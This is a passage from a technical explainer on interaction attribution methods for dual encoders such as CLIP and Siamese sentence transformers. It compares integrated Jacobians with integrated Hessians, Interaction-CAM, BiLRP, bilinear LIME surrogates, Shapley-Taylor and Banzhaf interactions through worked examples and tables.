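In the worked example, both row sums are 1. With the caption fixed, the score is $x_1^2+x_2$, and integrated gradients also gives each feature 1. The column sums are 3/2 and 1/2, which match the attributions for $y_1+y_1y_2$, the score with the picture fixed.

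A single column is also a heatmap, since for a fixed word $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the integrated-gradients attribution of $g(x)\cdot w_j$ to patch $i$. This is the usual calculation with the word's vector $w_j$ in place of the caption's embedding. Prompting CLIP with the word alone would use the embedding of that one-word prompt instead of $w_j$, so the two heatmaps can differ.

### Selecting a phrase or a box

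A three-dimensional table is hard to draw, so Moeller and colleagues let the reader select part of one input and see the matching contributions on the other. Selecting a phrase sums the columns for its tokens and shows the result as a heatmap over the image. Selecting a box sums the rows for the patches inside it and shades the caption's words by the result. Selecting both gives one number for their joint contribution to the score.

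Both views come from the same table, so they are consistent. The map for "a tennis court" is exactly the sum of its tokens' maps. However, positive and negative entries within the phrase can cancel in the sum, and a word split into more tokens has more entries in its total. In a study of which parts of speech sentence encoders rely on, Möller and colleagues instead averaged the entries of each word's tokens. Averages make long and short words easier to compare, but they no longer add up to the score.

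An entry is negative when $p_i$ and $w_j$ point in broadly opposite directions, which means that the pair lowered the score relative to the references. Negative entries are common. In S-MPNet, a sentence encoder that Möller and colleagues studied, 38% of the entries at layer 11 were below zero. In one sentence pair, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of its sentence and had negative entries at layers 7 and 11. This effect was absent at the encoder's output, where about 95% of all entries were positive. Setting negative values to zero, as many heatmap methods do, would remove this information, and the entries would no longer add up to the score relative to the references.

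Looking only at the strongest entries is also risky. They may show the most influential pairs, but their sum is often far from the score. Möller and colleagues ranked the entries for 1,000 sentence pairs by absolute value. The top 5% added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Getting the standard deviation below 5% took at least 78% of the entries.

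### Comparing two sentences or two pictures

The derivation also works for two texts. Both integrated Jacobians then come from the text encoder, and the result is a table of tokens by tokens. Möller and colleagues show one for two sentences about coffee, which S-MPNet gave a similarity score of 0.82. The table links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee". With 500 integration steps, the sum of the entries differed from the score by about 0.001.

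Moeller and colleagues do the same with CLIP's text encoder, using captions that describe one scene in different words. One caption has a hot dog on a table covered in confetti, and the other has a sausage in a bun surrounded by glitter. Selecting a phrase in one caption shades the words of the other. The table of contributions can show which phrases the encoder matches even when the captions share few words.

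When both inputs are images, each entry corresponds to a pair of patches, one from each image. ViT-B/32 gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 entries and ViT-B/16 gives 196 × 196 = 38,416. Selecting a box around an object in one image produces a heatmap over the other.

### What the calculation costs

One backward pass through a network gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs. An integrated-gradients heatmap needs derivatives of only one output, the score, so 50 steps take 50 backward passes. A Jacobian has one row for each of the embedding's 512 coordinates, so computing it row by row at 50 steps takes 25,600 backward passes for each encoder. The steps are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

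Starting from a late layer shortens each pass, because only the layers after it take part, and also reduces the number of steps needed. In S-MPNet, Möller and colleagues needed only 50 steps at layer 9 for the entries to add up to within about 0.005 of the score. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps to reach an error of about 0.002, and for earlier layers the error hadn't begun to settle after 2,500. The number of steps needed depends heavily on the model. In an equally deep encoder based on the language model RoBERTa, the errors had begun to settle at every layer by 2,500 steps, and even attributions to the input were off by only about 0.01.

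The method does not require retraining CLIP. The 2023 version required retraining to make the reference terms vanish, but *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024) showed how to avoid this. For CLIP, a programmer attaches a hook, a small function that runs when the network reaches a chosen layer. The hook replaces the layer's output with the points along the path. Standard backpropagation and a matrix multiplication then compute the word-region contributions, with no changes to the model's code.

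The factoring saves computation when one picture has many captions. The vectors $p_i$ depend only on the picture and its reference, so a program can compute them once and store them. For ViT-B/32, that means storing 49 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 25,000 numbers. Each new caption then requires computing only its own vectors $w_j$ and the dot products.

### Integrated Hessians

A different method with a similar name also uses integrated gradients to find interactions. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from a model with one input and look for pairs of features within it. They observe that the attribution of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so integrated gradients can explain it in turn. Applying the method to its own result shows how much feature $j$ contributed to the attribution of feature $i$. For two different features,

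$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Integrated Hessians are named after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. In this method, all features move along one shared line, whereas integrated Jacobians let the image and the caption move separately. Integrated Hessians also include an entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each feature with itself, and all the entries sum to $F(x)-F(x')$.

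Pairs within one input are useful for other questions. Janizek and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In "this movie was not bad", "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" on its own counts against a film. The table from integrated Jacobians has no entries for pairs of words in the same caption, so it can't show this kind of effect directly.

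The second derivatives cause a problem in the many networks that use ReLU, a function that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from straight pieces like this has second derivatives of zero wherever they exist, so the method finds no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. Integrated Jacobians avoid the problem because they use only first derivatives.

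One could apply integrated Hessians to CLIP by treating the picture and the caption as one long input, but some of the credit would then go to single features and to pairs within the picture or within the caption. In the worked example, $x_1^2y_1$ would give 4/9 of its value to the pair $(x_1,y_1)$ and the other 5/9 to the two features separately. The product $x_2y_1y_2$ would also give 4/9 to picture-caption pairs, and the rest to single features and the pair $(y_1,y_2)$. Picture-caption pairs would therefore receive 8/9 out of a total score of 2, while integrated Jacobians give them the full 2. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli call such credit to single features leakage, and find it in the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$, where integrated Hessians also assign 5/9 of $x_1x_2^2$ to $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately.

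In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020) also use second derivatives within one network, but do not integrate them along a path. Their Hessian-CAM measures how the importance of one image region changes as another region changes. For instance, a driving system's decision to stop may depend on the combination of a yield sign and a passing car. The derivatives describe only the effects of small changes to the actual image, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

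### Interaction-CAM

In *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) proposed Interaction-CAM, which extends Grad-CAM to models that compare two images. Grad-CAM makes heatmaps by using gradients to weight the feature maps inside a network. A feature map records how strongly one learned feature is active at each place in the image.

Moeller and colleagues present Interaction-CAM as a special case of their own method. Setting the references to zero and using a single step, at the input itself, reduces the contribution of a pair to

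$$a_i\Big[\sum_k\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial b_j}\Big]b_j$$

They suggest calling this formula "Jacobians × inputs", by analogy with gradient times input. The formula is the end-point calculation from the worked example, which gave a total of 4 when the score was 2.

The formula is a simplified reading of Interaction-CAM. The published algorithm reduces each feature map to one number and multiplies the two images' numbers to find features that are active in both. It then compares the gradients of every feature in one image with those of every feature in the other, and keeps only the largest value for each feature. It multiplies these two quantities to get the feature's weight, and sets negative weights to zero. The output is one heatmap per image, each of which takes the other image into account. The heatmaps have no entries for pairs of regions, so the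 published algorithm can't show which part of one image matched which part of the other.

Moeller and colleagues call a single step "the worst possible approximation" to the integrated Jacobians, but its accuracy also depends on where it is taken. In the worked example, one step halfway along each path would have given the correct table, because the derivatives there happen to equal their averages. CLIP's derivatives change in a more complicated way, so no single point is reliable and the method needs many.

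## What the contributions add up to, and the choices that affect it

With enough points on each path, the word-region contributions add up to $D$, the difference of four scores. It is tempting to read them as shares of CLIP's score $s(a,b)$, but the two totals differ by

$$s(a,b)-D=s(r_a,b)+s(a,r_b)-s(r_a,r_b)$$

The terms on the right are the scores of the black image with the real caption, the real picture with the padding caption, and the black image with the padding caption. For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues assume all three are close to zero, so the contributions approximately add up to the score.

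Suppose instead that a photograph and its caption score 0.30 and each of the three reference pairs scores 0.18, so $D$ is 0.12. A word-region pair with a contribution of 0.03 makes up a quarter of $D$ but only a tenth of the score. More integration steps won't close the gap between $D$ and the score, because it comes from the references, not the integral.

### Changing the model so that the sum is exact

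In their first version of the method, Möller and colleagues closed the gap by changing the model. They took a row of padding tokens as long as the input sentence as the reference $r$, and subtracted its embedding from the sentence's. If $e'$ is the original encoder, the new one is

$$e(c)=e'(c)-e'(r)$$

The reference's embedding is now the zero vector, so its dot product with any other embedding is zero. All three reference terms are therefore zero.

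The shift also changes the score. With the same reference for both sentences, multiplying out the new dot product gives

$$\big(e'(a)-e'(r)\big)\cdot\big(e'(b)-e'(r)\big)=e'(a)\cdot e'(b)-e'(a)\cdot e'(r)-e'(r)\cdot e'(b)+e'(r)\cdot e'(r)$$

The right-hand side is $D$ for the original encoder. The exact version therefore makes $D$ the model's score instead of decomposing the original score, and fine-tuning then trains the model to predict well with $D$.

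Möller and colleagues also had to replace cosine similarity with the plain dot product, because the zero vector has no direction and so no angle to any other vector. As a result, a sentence's similarity with itself is not necessarily 1.

They fine-tuned five models for five epochs on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs rated for similarity. S-MPNet and S-distillRoBERTa had already been trained to compare sentences, while the other three had only been trained as language models. The table gives 100 times the Spearman correlation, which measures how well a model's ranking of the pairs agrees with the ranking by the ratings.

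| Starting model | Standard version, cosine | Exact version, cosine | Exact version, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distillRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

Möller and colleagues call the loss in performance modest, since the best exact model is only 1.7 points below its standard counterpart. That comparison uses the cosine for both models, but the contributions add up exactly to the dot product, which reaches only 82.6, 5 points below the standard score.

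A model whose attributions are easy to compute accurately may still predict poorly. The RoBERTa-based encoder needed far fewer integration steps at early layers than S-MPNet, but it has the lowest correlations in the table.

Even when the contributions of all token pairs add up exactly to the score, the strongest pairs alone are a poor guide to it. On average, the top 5% of pairs left almost a quarter of the score unaccounted for, and their sum could even be negative. The partial sum had to include at least 92% of the pairs before its standard deviation fell to 2% of the score. In a pilot study of parts of speech, nouns and verbs dominated the strongest pairs. A list of a few strong noun and verb matches therefore fairly describes what the encoder weights most, but does not sufficiently explain how it reached its score.

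### Leaving the model unchanged

Fine-tuning is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to explain a model already in use, because the explanation then describes a different model. The 2024 follow-up, *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, addressed this with an exact version that keeps the cosine and predicts about as well as standard models, and with approximate contributions for unmodified models. The approximate contributions often agreed with the exact ones at deeper layers, but they aren't guaranteed to add up to the score.

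That agreement is encouraging for sentence encoders, but it is weak evidence about CLIP. In a Siamese encoder, the same row of padding can serve as the reference for both sentences. Its cosine with itself is exactly 1, so $s(r_a,r_b) = 1$, and $D$ equals the score only if the other two reference terms add up to 1. CLIP's references are a black picture and a padding caption, which go through different networks, so the sizes of the three reference terms in a Siamese encoder don't carry over to CLIP.

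CLIP's training doesn't push unrelated pairs towards a score of zero either. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a model whose unrelated pairs score around 0.2 can do as well in training as one whose unrelated pairs score around 0.

A high baseline doesn't necessarily make the attributions misleading. If all three reference terms equal the same number $c$, then $D=s(a,b)-c$, and the contributions in the table add up to the part of the score above the baseline, which is arguably the more useful part to explain. They are then misleading only if someone reads them as percentages of the full score.

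The harder case is a baseline that varies from caption to caption. For one picture and two captions $b$ and $b'$, with the same padding reference, the totals of the two tables differ by

$$D(a,b)-D(a,b')=\big[s(a,b)-s(a,b')\big]-\big[s(r_a,b)-s(r_a,b')\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the captions' CLIP scores with the real picture, and the second is the same difference with the black one. The tables explain CLIP's choice of caption only if the second difference is small. When one caption is compared with many pictures, as in image search, the pictures must instead score about equally with the padding caption.

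Anyone using the method can measure all this for a given pair with four embeddings and four dot products, which take almost no compute compared with the Jacobians. The difference between the sum of the table and $D$ is the numerical error, and the difference between $D$ and $s(a,b)$ is the effect of the references. Comparing the sum only with $s(a,b)$ mixes the two, and they can cancel.

### Is a black image uninformative?

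A reference should represent the absence of information, but captions can describe things that are black or dark. A black image may match "a street at night" or "a black cat" fairly well, and the four-score difference subtracts the score for that match.

This can distort the result for a single word. Adding up the column for word $j$ over the whole picture, including the class token, gives

$$\sum_iA_{ij}=\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot w_j$$

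where $w_j$ is the vector that the method assigns to the word. If the black image's embedding matches the vector for "black" about as well as the photograph's does, the column adds up to about zero. The word would then seem to contribute nothing, although the model may have recognised the cat's colour perfectly well.

The problem is more direct when attributing to pixels. Each contribution contains the factor $(a-r_a)_i$, the difference between the pixel value and its reference value. With an all-black reference image, this factor is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no credit for any word, and a black cat may be blank in the heatmap for "cat". Attributing to a hidden layer reduces this effect, though it doesn't remove the subtraction in the column total. The hidden vector at a black patch also depends on the rest of the picture, so it usually differs from the vector at the same place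 in an all-black image.

A grey, blurred or average picture would avoid treating black as special, but it would have its own associations, and no reference is neutral for every caption. Repeating the calculation with a second reference is a practical way to check whether the contributions of interest persist.

The padding caption is also an unusual input. In an ordinary caption, padding comes after the end marker, and the causal mask prevents it from affecting the embedding. CLIP is therefore unlikely to have learned that a text made only of padding means "no information".

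The reference could also be a real caption, such as "A dog is playing with stick", instead of padding. The contributions would then add up to how much higher CLIP scores the "frisbee" caption than the "stick" caption for the actual image, minus the same difference for the black image. This comparison is narrower than the one with padding, but it is close to what CLIP learned to do, which is to tell the matching caption from others. The two captions need the same number of tokens so that each vector in one has a counterpart in the other.

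### How many steps

Moeller and colleagues use 50 steps for CLIP. That can be plenty at a late layer of a sentence encoder. In one example from *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), two sentences have a similarity of 0.618, and 50 steps bring the sum to within 0.001 of it.

However, a number of steps that is enough for one model may not be enough for another, as the results for S-MPNet and the RoBERTa-based encoder show. Depth is one factor, since S-distillRoBERTa, which has fewer layers than either, needed few steps at every layer. The size of the total also matters. S-MPNet's average error at layer 9 with 50 steps was 0.005, which is under 1% of a similarity of 0.618 but about 4% of a $D$ of 0.12.

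Part of the error comes from placing the points at $1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$, which includes the end of the path but not the start. Moving every point back by half a step removes this error for derivatives that change at a constant rate, as in the earlier worked example, and usually reduces it for others.

The total can be accurate even when individual entries aren't, because errors in different pairs' contributions can cancel out. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the new table with the old one entry by entry is a stricter test than checking the sum.

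The points on the integration path may also be unlike any real input. Halfway between the vector for padding and the vector for "dog" there is usually no word, so the derivatives there describe how the encoder responds to an input it never receives in practice. Möller and colleagues suggest that the method might be improved by a discretised form of integrated gradients, whose path stays close to the vectors of real words.

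### Which layer

The method can start from the input or any hidden layer. The total is $D$ in every case, because running the rest of the network from the hidden vectors produces the same embeddings, so completeness can't help choose between layers. The choice does affect how the total is divided. S-MPNet's negative entries almost disappeared at the output, and in the RoBERTa-based encoder the mostly positive pattern already appeared in the last few layers before the output. A finding about how often a model penalises mismatches therefore applies only to the layer where the attributions were computed.

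In CLIP's image encoder, attributing a score to the output vectors would give every patch a contribution of zero, although this approach makes sense for sentence encoders that average their token vectors at the end, as many do. The second-to-last hidden layer, which Moeller and colleagues use, is the latest one at which patches can have nonzero contributions. It also requires the least computation of the usable layers.

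However, the vectors there have already exchanged information many times, so the contributions link positions rather than the words and patches themselves. Opitz and colleagues similarly warn that when methods align the last-layer vectors of two texts, mixing can obscure what each input token contributed.

The two-region example shows what mixing can do. Suppose the word "dog" matches only the dog region and "frisbee" only the frisbee region, each with a contribution of 0.3. Suppose also that by the second-to-last layer, a fifth of the information from "dog" has moved to the position of "frisbee". With the dog region in the top row and "dog" in the left column, the table changes as follows:

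$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.24&0.06\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

"Frisbee" now seems to match the dog slightly, but the total is still 0.6 and the image heatmap is the same, so checking the sums would not reveal the change. The causal mask prevents the reverse error, in which "dog" would seem to match the frisbee. Small contributions from a late word to an object named earlier therefore deserve more suspicion than those from an early word to an object named later. Image patches have no such mask, so the error can occur in either direction between them.

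The entries for the class token and the end marker, which a heatmap leaves out, may also make up much of the total. By the second-to-last layer, both have collected information through almost the whole network, and their vectors feed directly into the embeddings. Summing these entries separately shows how much of $D$ comes from the visible word-region pairs. If that share is small, the heatmap may still point to the right objects but leaves most of the score unexplained.

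At the input layer, the class token gets no credit because its vector is the same for every picture, including the black one. All of the image side's credit therefore goes to the patches, and each patch vector still represents only its own pixels. Those are good reasons to attribute at the input, but Moeller and colleagues consider this very computationally demanding. An intermediate layer would be a compromise, with less mixing than at the second-to-last layer and fewer steps than at the input.

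## Other definitions of an interaction between a word and a region

The worked example for integrated Jacobians used the score $s=x_1^2y_1+x_2y_1y_2$, with every feature at 1 and every reference at 0. The second product involves one picture feature and two caption features, so a table of pairs has to divide its value. Integrated Jacobians give half to $(x_2,y_1)$ and half to $(x_2,y_2)$. Other methods use different shares, and some give part of the value to the pair of caption features. Each division is correct under that method's definition of an interaction.

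### Multiplying patch vectors by text vectors

The simplest approach compares vectors directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, introduced the Image-Text Similarity Map, or ITSM. CLIP's vision transformer produces a final vector for every patch, although the score uses only the class token's. ITSM passes each patch vector through the linear map that CLIP applies to the class token, then takes its cosine with the text's embedding. Moeller and colleagues do the same with the vector of each caption token, which gives an entry for every pair:

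$$M_{ij}=\frac{(W_au_i)\cdot(W_bv_j)}{\lVert W_au_i\rVert\,\lVert W_bv_j\rVert}$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, $v_j$ is the vector of token $j$, and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are CLIP's two final linear maps. The calculation needs one pass through each encoder and no gradients.

The entries are similarities, however, and they don't add up to the score. They would come close in a model that averaged its token vectors, because the dot product of two averages is the average of all the pairwise dot products, but CLIP's vision transformer doesn't average them. Li and colleagues also rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, so some patch gets a 1 even if nothing in the picture matches the text.

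Li and colleagues found that background patches were usually closer to the text than the patches showing the object, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The background patches were still closer when they replaced the image encoder with DINO, whose attention locates objects better. They then kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained new final linear maps with different ways of combining the patch vectors into one. Averaging produced the same fault, while taking the largest value of each coordinate removed it. They conclude that averaging shifts features from objects to the background. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) reports the same reversal, along with scattered noise.

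Li and colleagues propose inverting the map as one remedy. An inverted map may well locate objects, but the need to invert it suggests that the original products are poor evidence of which patches raised the score.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at a network's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each supplied. BiLRP, the method of Eberle and colleagues, does this for pairs of neurons, one from each input. If the pair $(k,k')$ has relevance $R_{kk'}$, a pair $(j,j')$ in the layer below receives

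$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{kk'}\frac{a_ja_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{jj'}a_ja_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}\,R_{kk'}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$, and $\rho(w)=w+\gamma\max(0,w)$. A setting of $\gamma$ above zero gives positive connections extra weight.

Tracking every pair of neurons would take far too much memory, but the rule can be factored, so a program can run ordinary LRP once for each coordinate of each embedding, multiply the results, and sum over the coordinates. With CLIP's 512 coordinates, this would take 1,024 runs. Opitz and colleagues point out that integrated Jacobians have the same form, a product of two Jacobian-like matrices. Integrated Jacobians compute each matrix by averaging along a path, whereas BiLRP uses propagation rules. With $\gamma=0$, BiLRP reduces to the "Jacobians × inputs"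 formula from the comparison with Interaction-CAM. Eberle and colleagues prefer a positive $\gamma$ because gradients become noisier with every layer of a deep network.

BiLRP needs no black picture or padding caption, and its entries can add up to the score instead of the four-score difference $D$. Eberle and colleagues prove that the entries add up to the score only for ReLU networks without bias terms. CLIP's transformers have biases, and their attention and normalisation layers need their own propagation rules. When $\gamma$ is positive, two networks that compute the same function can have different BiLRP tables, so the table for $x_1^2y_1+x_2y_1y_2$ depends on which network computes it.

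### Fitting a bilinear model to masked inputs

Another approach needs only the model's scores. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) masks random parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models* (Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023) extended LIME to two inputs as InteractionLIME. Moeller and colleagues wrote their own version for CLIP.

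Let $z^a_i$ be 1 if patch $i$ stays in the picture and 0 if the picture's average colour replaces it. Let $z^b_j$ be 1 if token $j$ stays in the caption and 0 if a padding token replaces it. The simple model, called a surrogate, is

$$\varphi(z^a,z^b)=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,z^a_iz^b_j+c$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ counts only when both the patch and the token are present, and the fitted table $W$ is the explanation. The fit minimises the squared error over $N$ masked picture-caption pairs with CLIP scores $s_n$:

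$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\pi_n\big(s_n-\varphi(z^a_n,z^b_n)\big)^2$$

The factor $\pi_n$ gives more weight to masked pairs that still resemble the originals. It is the average of two cosine similarities, one between the embeddings of the masked and original images and one between the embeddings of the masked and original captions.

Moeller and colleagues drew 1,000 masked pairs, dropping each part with a probability of 0.3. With ViT-B/16 and a ten-token caption, the surrogate has 1,960 weights and a constant, so 1,000 scores can't determine them uniquely. The resulting table of weights therefore also depends on the penalty on large weights and the details of the optimisation. Moeller and colleagues found that the fit needed extensive tuning before it was stable.

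The worked example is small enough to use all 16 possible masks. With equal weight on each mask, the best fit is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{31}{30}&\tfrac1{30}\\[2pt]\tfrac{11}{30}&\tfrac{11}{30}\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=-\tfrac{3}{40}$$

The pair $(x_1,y_2)$ gets 1/30, although no product in the score contains both features. More samples wouldn't help, because the fit already includes every mask. The surrogate has no terms for single features, so the fit approximates their effects with the pair terms.

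### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley interactions also start from masked inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the parts in the set $S$ remain. For two parts $i$ and $j$ outside $S$, define

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big]-\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the deletion test for a patch and a word, except that other parts may be missing too. In the worked example, $\Delta$ for $(x_2,y_1)$ is 1 if $y_2$ is in $S$ and 0 if it isn't. The value of the interaction therefore depends on how often $y_2$ is in $S$.

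*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) adds the parts in a random order, evaluates $\Delta_{ij}$ with only the parts that come before both $i$ and $j$, and averages over all orders. For the product $x_2y_1y_2$, the pair $(x_2,y_1)$ gets 1/3 because $y_2$ comes before both in a third of the orders. By the same reasoning, $(x_2,y_2)$ and the word-word pair $(y_1,y_2)$ also get 1/3 each, which adds up to the product's value of 1. The other product's whole value goes to $(x_1,y_1)$, so the total is 2, the same as the score.

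The index is the only one that satisfies five conditions. Three extend the usual conditions for Shapley values, such as treating interchangeable parts alike. The fourth, efficiency, requires the entries to add up to the total. The fifth, interaction distribution, keeps joint effects of three or more parts out of the single terms, which is why the single terms are all zero here. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes integrated Hessians as a continuous analogue of this index.

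An older definition, the Shapley interaction index, does not satisfy the efficiency condition. For $x_2y_1y_2$, it gives 1/2 to each pair and the ordinary Shapley value of 1/3 to each single feature. These values sum to 5/2, but the product is worth 1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the single-feature values already sum to the total, so the overall sum is correct only if the pair values sum to zero.

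### FIxLIP

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues built FIxLIP for models like CLIP. Like InteractionLIME, it fits a simple model to the scores of masked inputs, but its model has more terms. The parts are all the patches and tokens together. For any set $M$ of parts that remain, $\nu(M)$ is CLIP's score for the masked picture with the masked caption. The fitted model is

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

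It has a constant, a term for every patch and token, and a term for every pair, including two words or two regions. With $n$ parts, the best fit minimises

$$\sum_{M}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\big(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\big)^2$$

The weight on $M$ is the probability of drawing $M$ when each part independently stays with probability $p$. At $p=0.5$ every mask has the same weight, and a higher $p$ puts more weight on nearly complete inputs. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues want to be able to raise $p$ because a picture with most patches missing can be unrecognisable, and a caption with most words missing can be ambiguous.

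The pair terms of the best fit are weighted Banzhaf interactions. Each is the average of $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ when every other part is in $S$ with probability $p$. For $(x_2,y_1)$, this average is $p$, the probability that $y_2$ is present. As $p$ approaches 1, the pair term becomes the deletion test on the full input. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the interaction between the two parts on an otherwise empty input.

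For the product $x_2y_1y_2$, the whole fit is

$$p\,(x_2y_1+x_2y_2+y_1y_2)-p^2(x_2+y_1+y_2)+p^3$$

At $p=0.5$, each of the three pairs gets 1/2, each single feature gets −1/4, and the constant is 1/8. The arithmetic for each number of features kept is:

| Features kept | Fitted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/8 − 1/4 = −1/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 − 2/4 + 1/2 = 1/8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 − 3/4 + 3/2 = 7/8 | 1 |

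The fit is off by 1/8 on every input. It reproduces the other product exactly, so its value for the full input is 15/8 instead of 2. Raising $p$ reduces the error on the full input but increases it on the empty input. At $p=0.8$, the full input is off by only 0.008, but the fit gives 0.512 for the empty input, whose true value is 0.

The single terms are negative because they correct for the three pair terms, which add up to 3/2 for a product worth 1. They don't mean that $x_2$ lowered the score. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues calculate a part's heatmap value by adding $p$ times the sum of its pair terms to its single term. For $x_2$ that gives −1/4 + ½(1/2 + 1/2) = 1/4.

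The 196 patches of ViT-B/16 and a 30-token caption have $2^{226}$ possible masks, so FIxLIP has to sample them. Sampling takes less computation with a dual encoder, because a program can encode 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions separately, then score every picture against every caption to get a million scores from 2,000 encodings. FIxLIP can draw the picture masks and caption masks separately because it keeps or masks each patch and token independently. It is unknown whether Shapley weights can be separated in this way, which is one reason for using Banzhaf interactions.

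The million scores reuse the same masks, so they carry less information than a million independent ones. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues prove that the estimate of the squared error is still unbiased. With these numbers, their bounds put the estimate's variance between what a million independent samples would give and what 500 would give.

The same picture and caption have 25,425 pairs: 5,880 join a word and a region, 435 join two words, and 19,110 join two regions. One shortcut keeps only the words and regions with the strongest first-order attributions. Keeping 72 of them leaves 2,556 pairs, but it can discard a region whose strong match with one word cancels a strong mismatch with another.

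The other shortcut fits only the word-region pairs. This doesn't change the word-region entries if the model keeps the single terms and is fitted over all masks. In the worked example, they remain 1, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and only the single terms and the constant change. InteractionLIME's surrogate has the same word-region pairs, and it gave 11/30 instead of 1/2 only because it has no single terms.

### How one word changes a patch's attribution

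Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli define meta-attributions, which divide a patch's heatmap value among the words of the caption. More generally, for any two features $i$ and $j$, the meta-attribution $\varphi_{j\to i}$ is feature $j$'s Shapley share of feature $i$'s attribution, with $i$ always present.

The effect of $j$ on $i$ can differ from the effect of $i$ on $j$. For example, if $x_1$ and $y_1$ are two inputs to one function, ordinary integrated gradients divides $x_1^2y_1$ into 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $y_1$. Removing either feature reduces the other's attribution to zero, so $y_1$ contributes 2/3 to the attribution of $x_1$, while $x_1$ contributes 1/3 to that of $y_1$. If the underlying attributions are Shapley values, the two directions are equal and add up to the Shapley-Taylor interaction. For $(x_2,y_1)$, that is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

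For CLIP, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli compute only the effects of words on patches. In the worked example, using integrated gradients for the picture's heatmap, $y_1$ gets all of $x_1$'s value, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ each get half of $x_2$'s. Integrated Jacobians give the same table. The two methods differ if the second product is $x_2y_1y_2^2$. Integrated Jacobians give 1/3 to $y_1$ and 2/3 to $y_2$, but the meta-attributions remain equal because they depend only on whether a word is present.

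The method can also measure the joint effect of two words on a patch, as Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli show for "black" and "dog". In the worked example, neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ by itself changes $x_2$'s value, but together they add 1 to it. This joint effect represents the three-way product directly, whereas a table of pairs has to divide the product among the pairs.

Meta-attributions work with any heatmap method that accepts masked captions, but they share its faults. They sum to the heatmap's values, which may not sum to the score. For example, when $x_1^2y_1$ equals 1, its gradient-times-input attributions sum to 3.

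### Whether two words can interact

The table below gives the results for the full score. The bilinear and Banzhaf fits weight all masks equally, and a dash means the method has no such term.

| Method | $(x_1,y_1)$ | $(x_1,y_2)$ | $(x_2,y_1)$ | $(x_2,y_2)$ | $(y_1,y_2)$ | Single terms | Constant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – | – | 2 |
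| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – | 2 |
| Faithful Banzhaf, $p=0.5$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 each for $x_2$, $y_1$, $y_2$ | 1/8 | 15/8 |
| Bilinear surrogate | 31/30 | 1/30 | 11/30 | 11/30 | – | – | −3/40 | 69/40 |

Integrated Jacobians and faithful Banzhaf agree on 1/2 by coincidence. If the second product had a third word, $x_2y_1y_2y_3$, integrated Jacobians would give 1/3 to each of three word-region pairs. Faithful Banzhaf would give 1/4 to each of six pairs, and Shapley-Taylor would give 1/6 to each of the same six.

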